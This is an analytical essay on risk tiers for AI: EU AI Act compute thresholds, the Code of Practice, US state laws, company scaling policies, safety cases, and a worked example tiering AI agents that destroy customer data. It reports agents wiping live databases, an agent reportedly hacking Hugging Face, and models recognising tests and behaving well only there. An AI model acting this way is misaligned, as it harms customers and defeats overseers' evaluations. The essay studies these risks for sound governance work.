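A tolerable rate of discrimination in a harmonised standard would also face a legal objection based on fundamental rights. EU law allows interference with most rights only if it is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and it never allows interference with a few, such as the right not to be tortured. When a program rejects a woman because of her sex, she has a claim even if this happens to only one applicant in 10,000. A tolerable rate would look like permission to discriminate, and a court might well refuse to accept it.

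These are good reasons not to put one number for everyone in prEN 18228, but weaker reasons for leaving everything to the provider. The committee could specify what a company must measure for each major use, such as shortlisting rates and wrongful rejections by sex for hiring tools, and require it to justify its limits against those measurements. The Commission's request leaves room for this, since it allows accuracy metrics and levels for particular kinds of system. A body with a political mandate could then set the limits, as the Commission did when it put the railways' two numerical targets in a regulation.

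## Setting risk tiers for frontier AI models

The EU's legislature wrote a threshold for general-purpose models into the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). American states use 10²⁶. Above these thresholds, companies do most of the risk grading themselves. They define levels of dangerous capability, test whether a model has reached them and choose the safeguards.

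### The line at 10²⁵

The AI Act works in four steps:

1. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations.
2. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides.
3. The Commission can also put a model below the line in the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It looks at such things as test results and the number of users.
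4. The provider of a model in the tier must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council may block. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

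The Commission's 2021 proposal set risk tiers only for uses of AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models. In June 2023 Parliament wanted duties for every foundation model, and executives of more than 150 companies warned that this would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules, which civil society groups wanted to keep. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that hoped to catch up with American companies.

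The December 2023 compromise placed light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones only on those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with a code of practice to fill in the details. The Commission said at the time that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and no European model came close.

The negotiators met in private, and there seems to be no public record of why they chose 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶, the figure in a US executive order of that October. Nobody appears to have derived the threshold from an amount of harm. Most likely, the negotiators knew which models they wanted to cover and set it just below them.

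### Tiers that providers write for themselves

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet the duties for systemic risk. Independent experts wrote three drafts and a final version, with comments from about a thousand participants. Every signatory must assess four named risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

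For each of these, the provider must define risk tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must also explain why the risk is acceptable at each tier, leave a safety margin, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must reduce it before going ahead.

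A provider might, for example, define its first tier for cyberattacks as "saves a skilled attacker time" and its second as "breaks into a well-defended company without help". A model that reaches the first tier needs filters and monitoring. The second is set in advance to warn the provider if a model becomes that capable. The rule requiring an unreached tier is clever because it keeps a provider from running out of tiers just as its models become most dangerous.

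But the Code leaves each provider to define its own tiers. Another provider could set its first tier where this one has its second, and both could comply. The draft standard on risk management would similarly let two makers of hiring tools differ and both comply. The Code does require independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.

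The dispute over the drafts was mostly about which risks a provider must grade. The first draft, of November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, neither was a separate item on the compulsory list. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become voluntary, and Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process. Campaigners also complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters.

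The final text gave the critics part of what they wanted. Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they look for systemic risks beyond the compulsory list, but that list still has four entries. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code went far beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most other large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the whole Code.

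These changes are easier to trace than changes in a JTC 21 standard because the drafts were published, but the drafts don't show whose argument persuaded the drafters. Anthropic's most elaborate threshold is now for automated AI research, which the drafters dropped as a separate item.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's first attempt, in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶-operation threshold. It requires much less of developers, so covering the wrong models does less harm. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

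SB 53 sorts developers as well as models into tiers. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish certain information about it and report serious incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law lets the developer choose those thresholds.

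The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. To set a SIL, an engineer would also need to know how often such an incident is tolerable, but the law refers only to a "foreseeable and material risk".

New York has a similar law with the same compute figure. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed a bill that adds reporting requirements for large developers (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois law goes further than California's by requiring an independent auditor to review developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). All three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, if any appear (Morrison Foerster,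 *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

The case for letting companies set the levels is that nobody else knows enough yet. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing the practices and government bodies checking their claims. This is reasonable as long as someone checks those claims and the law covers the models that matter.

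### How fast the line erodes

Compute stands in for capability, much as the time an implant spends in the body stands in for danger in the EU's device rules. The difference is that hips do not get six times more effective every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale so that they could compare models from different years. They estimated that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves about sixfold a year, so each year developers can reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute:

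| Years later | Operations for what once took 10²⁵ | Operations for what once took 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Three years after the December 2023 deal, training a model with capabilities that required 10²⁵ operations at the time of the deal might take fewer than 10²³. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The estimate is rough, since progress is uneven and an average rate need not hold for every skill, but even if it were ten times too low, the model would still fall well below the 10²⁵ threshold.

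A real case came early. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the size of its V3 model in December 2024: 37 billion parameters in use at a time, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU's threshold. Within weeks DeepSeek had used it to build R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming.

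It has also become harder to say what counts as training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when legislators drafted the Act, 90 to 99 per cent of the compute went into pretraining, the first and longest stage. Developers now gain a good deal from later stages, from data that other models generate, and from distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and another 5 × 10²⁴ to generate data for it, the total is above the threshold, but the training alone is well below it. According to the Act's recitals, generating synthetic data counts towards the total, but outsiders trying to estimate that total usually have no idea how much data the developer generated.

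In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Some of these models had used much less, he said, and some had advanced the frontier. He added that, because of the 10²⁶ threshold, the rules had not covered a July incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

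The statement covers only "most" models, so the largest may still exceed the threshold. A commenter under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, made this point about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. If those models do exceed it, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a developer, but a Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations does not need the disclosures the law requires for each frontier model. The original post concluded more broadly that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters are at risk of failing. That seems right for any agreement meant to last more than a few years.

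### Keeping compute as a first filter

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently than they do. A company that asks for a rule likely to catch more of its own models deserves some credit, though the rule would catch its smaller competitors' models too. At a sixfold gain each year, a tenfold cut makes up for about fifteen months of progress:

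log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years

So the threshold would need to fall again in 2027 or 2028, and each cut would cover more models that nobody is worried about. A fixed threshold also covers more of these models as training budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

Whether a tier's compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the tier is for, and the AI Act is unclear about this. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the tier is meant for the most advanced models at any given time, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. If it is meant for models that could help somebody make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as such models take less compute to train, because the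 weapon would be just as deadly.

None of the alternatives to a compute threshold is ready to replace it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no compute figure and a boundary that moves with the technology. This definition is closer to what people care about, but a company cannot use it to tell whether it has to notify anyone at a given time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but pointed out that loss does not measure what a model learns in later training, including how to write code and solve scientific problems. Testing capabilities directly is the obvious choice, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant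 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that speed up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Compute has two advantages that none of these has. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while a regulator can still act. And two honest engineers with the same records and counting rules will get about the same total, which is more agreement than engineers can expect on ASILs. A first filter also doesn't have to be accurate if the second step is. The AI Act already has a second step, in which providers can argue for a model's removal from the tier and the Commission can add smaller models. Adding smaller models is the weak point, because nobody has to report them and the Commission, with 36 staff, will struggle to find the dangerous ones.

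A better design would set a low compute threshold that triggers only a light duty, such as running a fixed set of tests and reporting the results. Those results would determine whether the developer faces heavier duties. A sixfold gain in efficiency would still let some models fall below the threshold, but because the initial duty is light, legislators could set the threshold low enough to last a while.

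### What the companies grade

Companies defined capability levels for AI models before legislators did. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy paired capability levels with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. GovAI adds that frameworks like this one served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the AI Act.

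Three frameworks show the range:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research | "High" and "Critical" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
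| What triggers a move | The company determines that a model, or its rate of progress, meets the threshold | Tests and expert judgement indicate the capability | Early-warning tests, set to go off before the level |
| What follows | Stronger safeguards and a published analysis | Safeguards before release at High, and already during development at Critical | A response plan, and a safety case before release |
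| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI, California and Anthropic set different thresholds for the most serious harms. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, while California law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 casualties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophe" to mean existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and says in a footnote that it adopts no statutory definition.

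The boundaries also change quickly. IEC 61508 has had two editions since the late 1990s, while Anthropic's policy had nine versions in less than three years. The changes were often sensible. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two, and in May 2026 it rewrote the one for novel weapons to fit the actual threat better. Anthropic records each change in public, but a company that changes a threshold while its models are approaching it will always have trouble showing that it did so for the right reason.

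The biggest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came in version 3.0, in February 2026. It separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said the company could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development. OpenAI's framework likewise allows the company to relax a requirement if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without the same safeguards.

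IEC 61508 has no such clause, so an owner may not run a reactor at a lower safety integrity level because the plant down the road does. AI companies have a stronger case, because a reactor's neighbours are safe if its own shutdown works, whereas somebody who wants a weapon will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. But every developer can make this argument about every other, and then no developer is held to its level. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, to approve any risk report that relies heavily on this argument, though an outside regulator would be a more convincing safeguard.

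### A factor of 1.97

The automated research threshold is the most exact of Anthropic's four capability thresholds. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. In the policy's example, models normally improve ninefold a year in effective compute, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in one year.

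In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 would mean progress of about 76-fold (9^1.97), against 81-fold at the threshold of 2. These differ by about 7 per cent, and no measurement of AI progress is that precise. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

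On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. The day before, it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. These statements can both be true because the report is about a single model, while the investor statement is about the company's pace. But Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and Zinner found no separate announcement.

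Acting on a forecast is the right policy, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a risk level triggered then comes too late. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR had seen more than the public, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some of that information, including the forecasts for future models.

The consequences of meeting the threshold are also weaker than they sound. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, carry out ambitious security projects, and examine its models for dangerous goals and publish the results for outside review. It separately recommends that developers at this point be able to keep out the strongest attackers, including states, but this is one of the recommendations it does not promise to follow unilaterally.

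### Levels without a tolerable rate

Companies' capability levels resemble SILs in attaching safeguards to grades, but they grade the danger rather than the protection against it. This makes them closer to the severity-based levels of Britain's 1996 defence standard.

Capability levels usually don't include a numerical limit on how often the harm may happen. Suppose two companies have models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. One company's filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous attempts and the other's stop 99.9 per cent. If each faces 1,000 such attempts a year, ten get through at the first company and one at the second. Anthropic's policy requires "a strong argument" that such users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Either company could claim to have such an argument, and the policy gives no number for deciding whether ten is too many.

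The companies have decent reasons for this. They have no accident statistics to start from, which even the railways had. Attackers don't fail at random, so a filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts in a test may stop none once somebody publishes a way around it. A very low failure rate would also take far too long to confirm, as it does for software at SIL 4. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a threshold has been passed or which safeguards will be enough.

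These are better reasons to avoid false precision than to give no figure at all. The German and British railway engineers disagreed by a factor of 800,000 on one hazard, and anyone could see the disagreement and ask why because both had written down a number. A company could likewise publish the yearly probability of catastrophe it considers tolerable, along with its estimate of the actual probability as a range. Even if the figures were wrong, others could question them.

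At present the estimates are expressed in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It bases this on four separate arguments, which draw on earlier models, deliberately bad training, the training actually used and tests of the finished model. It rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of each argument alone.

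Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one only if they don't fail together. Two shutdown systems that share a power supply have the same problem. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could undermine several of the four arguments at once, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may notice tests more often than it believes. The report still has value, but its conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on a judgement about how independent the arguments are, and a reader would want to see that judgement in numbers.

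Risk tiers for frontier AI also differ from SILs in who does the checking. IEC 61508 requires an independent organisation to assess a SIL 4 function. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk, and it treats this review as an experiment. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release. The policy states that, ideally, third parties would decide whose arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block dangerous training.

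### Safety cases, with half the method

Anthropic has replaced its AI Safety Levels with arguments for safety at each threshold, though it keeps the name ASL-3 for one set of protections. Google DeepMind explicitly asks for safety cases. Britain's Ministry of Defence made a similar change in 2004, when it stopped prescribing safety integrity levels. Professional safety-case writers have noticed that something was lost in the change.

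Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that AI researchers cite the record of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries to justify using them for AI. That record comes from a particular method, so it doesn't support AI safety cases that leave the method out.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of safety cases for frontier AI. In those industries a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is scrapped. Under most proposals for frontier AI, developers would make the case when a finished model is about to be released, and would argue that it is safe because tests found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, where the safety argument is based on decisions engineers made throughout development as well as on crash-free tests. For an AI model, those decisions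 would include which data to leave out of training and whether to build a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

They also find errors in how safety cases are constructed. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results support it. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that confirms a decision already made. The Nimrod's safety case had roughly this problem, and a company with a release date faces about as much pressure to reach the convenient answer.

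An engineer can explain why a turbine blade holds, but an AI developer often can't explain why a model refuses a request. Careful decisions in training therefore prove less about the result than careful decisions in engine design do. This lack of understanding also weakens a safety case built late from tests, because a developer who doesn't know why the model behaved well in a test has little reason to expect the same behavior outside it.

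Ryan Greenblatt, in an argument that Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of arguing that their systems are safe, because having to argue for safety distorts their thinking. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk throughout development. An earlier AI proposal was to have a second team write a "risk case" against the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This fairly corrects the history, but it does not show that a company that currently approves its own safety argument would be wrong to pay someone to argue the other side.

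A standards committee could settle some of this, such as what a safety case must contain at each level and who has to review it. But by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, and there was no sign of a request in the following weeks. There also seems to be no published ISO or IEC standard with tiers for frontier models. Providers can rely on the Code of Practice in the meantime, but it does not carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. If the Commission does request one, the companies' own levels will be the most detailed ones available when the committee starts work.

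## Drafting and testing an AI tier scheme: a worked example

AI companies' capability levels mostly do not specify a tolerable rate of harm, partly because the worst harms they cover have never happened. A committee that wants to try setting such a rate could start with a harm that already occurs. AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a company's own software to carry out tasks, sometimes destroy their customers' data by mistake.

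In April 2026 an AI agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). In July another agent mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of what it destroyed, according to Antipov in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). In October an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, 2026). In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved. Converting that count to a rate requires the total hours agents worked. If they worked a billion hours, the rate would be one case in about 5 million hours, and if they worked ten billion, one in about 53 million.

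Suppose a committee has to write risk tiers for this hazard. All the figures in its draft are illustrative.

### From one lost database to a limit for the model

The committee first decides to class deployments, where a deployment is one version of a model with a given set of permissions in a given kind of customer system. The model alone is the wrong unit because what it can do depends on its permissions. For example, a model that can only read files cannot delete any. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools and interfaces.

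The committee next chooses how to measure harm, and settles for counting events. Money would make different hazards comparable, but customers rarely know what their data is worth until they lose it. Counting records would make losing a million lines of old server logs worse than losing the video files for a season of television. A "loss" is the destruction of live data that the customer did not ask for and cannot undo within a day. An "attempt" is a command that would destroy live data if nothing stopped it. People can apply this measure, but it counts a small loss as much as a ruinous one.

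The committee then tolerates one loss a year over 100 million agent-hours:

1 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10⁻⁸ losses per hour

Engineers cannot derive that figure. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability before anyone tests the system, and to record its reasons. The committee also has to decide whether to limit the hourly rate of losses or the total number. If agents work ten times as many hours next year, the same rate permits ten losses instead of one. The committee chooses to limit the total, so the hourly limit has to fall as use grows.

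Two safeguards stand between an attempt and a loss. A filter blocks 90 per cent of destructive commands, and a backup lets the customer recover from 90 per cent of the rest. If they fail independently, 1 per cent of attempts end in a loss (0.1 × 0.1), and the model may make this many attempts:

10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in a million hours

Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million test hours without an attempt, by the formula for failure-free testing. That is easier for an AI agent than for a railway signal, because 10,000 copies of the agent can complete the hours in 12 and a half days.

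The test hours must be representative, however, and an agent's work varies. Levy and Perl divide the budget for an emergency braking system among conditions such as glare and scratched lenses, and weight each by how often a car meets it. The same method works here:

| Kind of work (illustrative) | Share of hours | Attempts allowed per hour of such work | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
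| Away from live data | 90% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| On live data | 9% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Moving or cleaning up live data | 1% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All work | 100% | | 10⁻⁶ |

If customers like the agent and let it spend 5 per cent of its time cleaning up, and less on work away from live data, the total rises to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. That is almost three times the limit, even though the model is no worse than before. Testing each kind of work separately would guard against this, but it would take nearly 16 million hours, most of them on the safest work, which has the strictest limit.

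### Three tiers

The committee can think of three different sets of requirements, so it writes three tiers:

| Tier | What the agent can do | Attempts allowed per hour (illustrative) | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It cannot change or delete live data | None set | Evidence that the block on access works |
| 2 | It can, but a filter and a protected backup stop 99% of attempts from becoming losses | 10⁻⁶ | Three million test hours, separate tests of the safeguards, and a log of blocked attempts |
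| 3 | It can, and at least one of these safeguards is missing | 10⁻⁸ if neither is present | A person approves every command that deletes data |

(The tiers have numbers because the letter C has enough meanings already.)

With neither safeguard, a provider in tier 3 would need 300 million test hours, or about three and a half years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. The model would be obsolete by then, so the draft requires human approval instead. This requirement is weak if the agent asks for approval 200 times a day, because people stop reading the requests. It would mainly make tier 3 so tedious that providers and customers fix their backups and move to tier 2, which is what the committee wants.

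### Breaking the assumptions

The draft depends on the two safeguards failing independently. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". Checking it is laborious, since a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

Suppose that half of the attempts that get past the filter also defeat the backup, because both rely on the same administrator password. The share of attempts that end in a loss becomes:

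0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent

The model has not changed and still passes its test, but the customers can now expect up to five or six losses a year. Changing the password would be easier than getting back to one loss a year by improving the model. The model would have to attempt destruction no more than once in 5.5 million hours, and the test would take 16.5 million hours.

A model might also detect when it is being tested, a possibility that worried participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper. If it detects half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only 1.5 million of the three million hours are evidence about its ordinary behaviour.

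| What is true (illustrative) | Highest rate of attempts consistent with the test | Attempts that end in a loss | Losses a year, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft's assumptions hold | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 1 |
| Half of the filter's failures also defeat the backup | 10⁻⁶ | 5.5% | 5.5 |
| The model recognises half of the tests | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 2 |
| The model recognises nine tests in ten | 10⁻⁵ | 1% | 10 |
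| Half of the failures are shared, and the model recognises half of the tests | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5% | 11 |

All five rows use the same test report of three million hours without an attempt. If the model recognises every test, the report gives no upper bound on how often it makes attempts outside tests, and more test hours will not change that.

The first problem is fairly easy to find. Testers can issue destructive commands in a copy of a customer's system, using the agent's real permissions. If 300 such commands cause no loss, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent get through the filter. Together with the test of the model, that gives at least 90 per cent confidence in both results. But the commands have to resemble those an agent would issue, and an agent that persists with a task may try to get round the filter.

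Test recognition is harder to deal with, but real use provides a check. At the permitted rate, 100 million hours of use a year would produce 100 attempts. The filter should block 90 of them, or seven or eight a month. At that rate, 16 or more blocked attempts in a month would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. If the log records 40 in the first month, either the test or the mix of work was wrong, and the provider will probably learn this before a customer loses anything.

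### Twenty cases and two raters

A tier is of little use if people cannot agree on what belongs in it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same result. Before it votes, the committee can test whether its draft does this by asking raters who did not help write it to assign the same twenty written cases to tiers without conferring.

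Suppose two raters class the cases like this:

| | Rater B: tier 1 | Rater B: tier 2 | Rater B: tier 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: tier 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Rater A: tier 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Rater A: tier 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

They agree on 15 cases, or 75 per cent. Some of that is luck, since two people who assigned tiers at random in these proportions would also agree now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The expected agreement by chance is the sum, over the tiers, of one rater's share multiplied by the other's:

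(0.30 × 0.30) + (0.45 × 0.40) + (0.25 × 0.30) = 0.345

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

(0.75 − 0.345) ÷ (1 − 0.345) = 0.62

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reading, which is that values above 0.6 are acceptable and those above 0.8 are strong. The draft passes narrowly. If rater B had moved one case from tier 2 to tier 3, against rater A's view, kappa would have been 0.55.

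The committee should also choose its version of kappa in advance. A weighted kappa counts a one-tier disagreement as less serious than a two-tier one, and with quadratic weights the same twenty cases score 0.78. The choice made a similar difference in *Beyond Training* (2026), where two raters scored seven ways of governing AI and their ratings gave 0.53 unweighted and 0.74 weighted. The unweighted figure is better for this draft because the step from tier 2 to tier 3 determines whether an agent may delete data without asking.

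Easy cases cause a different problem. If one rater puts all twenty in tier 1 and the other puts 19 there, they agree on 95 per cent, but chance alone would produce the same agreement, so kappa is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of zero on some of its tasks despite high raw agreement. The committee should therefore spread the twenty cases over the tiers, with plenty near the boundaries, and publish the whole table as well as the kappa.

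Two raters are also too few. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act into categories. Kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 across categories and pairs of raters, so a committee with only two raters could have reported strong agreement just because of which two it picked. Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters, ranged from 0.61 to 0.73.

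People don't always agree with themselves either. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 users of a common scale for the severity of software flaws. Nine months later, 59 of them rated flaws again, and 68 per cent of those changed a severity level. Most users thought the scale inconsistent but still found it useful, which may be the most a committee can hope for. But if raters change their answers that much, a company can delay until it gets a more favourable rating.

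The raters should be people like those who will use the scheme. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large industrial company use an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the AI Act. The employees struggled with terms such as "safety component", which the Act and the EU's machinery law define differently. Some based their answers about banned practices on how somebody might misuse their system instead of on its intended use. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. They looked up definitions and examples more than any other help, so the committee should write these for "live data" and "protected backup" before it discusses kappa.

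### Rewording a case

High agreement doesn't show that a scheme is hard to game. All the raters may accept the same flattering description. The committee should therefore rewrite each case without changing what the agent does, and give the new versions to other raters:

| Original case | Reworded case | Tier | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes duplicate customer records, with no backup | Keeps customer records tidy, with no backup | From 3 to 1 | Ask what the agent's account is able to delete, whatever the task is called |
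| Writes code on a test system, and its password also opens the live one | Writes code on a test system | From 2 to 1 | Ask what the agent can reach, wherever it is supposed to work |
| Has a nightly backup that the agent could erase | Has a nightly backup | From 3 to 2 | Require a copy outside the agent's permissions and a recent trial restoration |

The second case is close to what Antipov describes. The tier of an agent meant for a test database should be based on the live database it can reach by mistake, even though the agent looks harmless on paper.

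Some small changes should move a tier. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* tried to classify 628 German AI start-ups under the AI Act from public descriptions, and could not settle 69 of them. For example, a program that plans shifts from expected customer numbers might be low-risk, but could become high-risk if it also uses the employees' characteristics. That changes what the program does, although it may add only three words to a website. The committee therefore checks whether the facts changed, because if the tier fell and they did not, the draft has a loophole.

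After repairing the draft, the committee needs twenty new cases. The raters have learned the old ones, and so have the drafters.

### Rules for revision

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates to a risk model, rather than the calendar alone. For the committee's scheme, each assumption in the calculation suggests an event that should force a review:

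- The provider changes the model or gives the agent new permissions.
- Any customer suffers a loss.
- The filter blocks 16 or more attempts in a month.
- The share of time spent on moving or cleaning up live data doubles.
- Somebody finds evidence that the model recognises tests.
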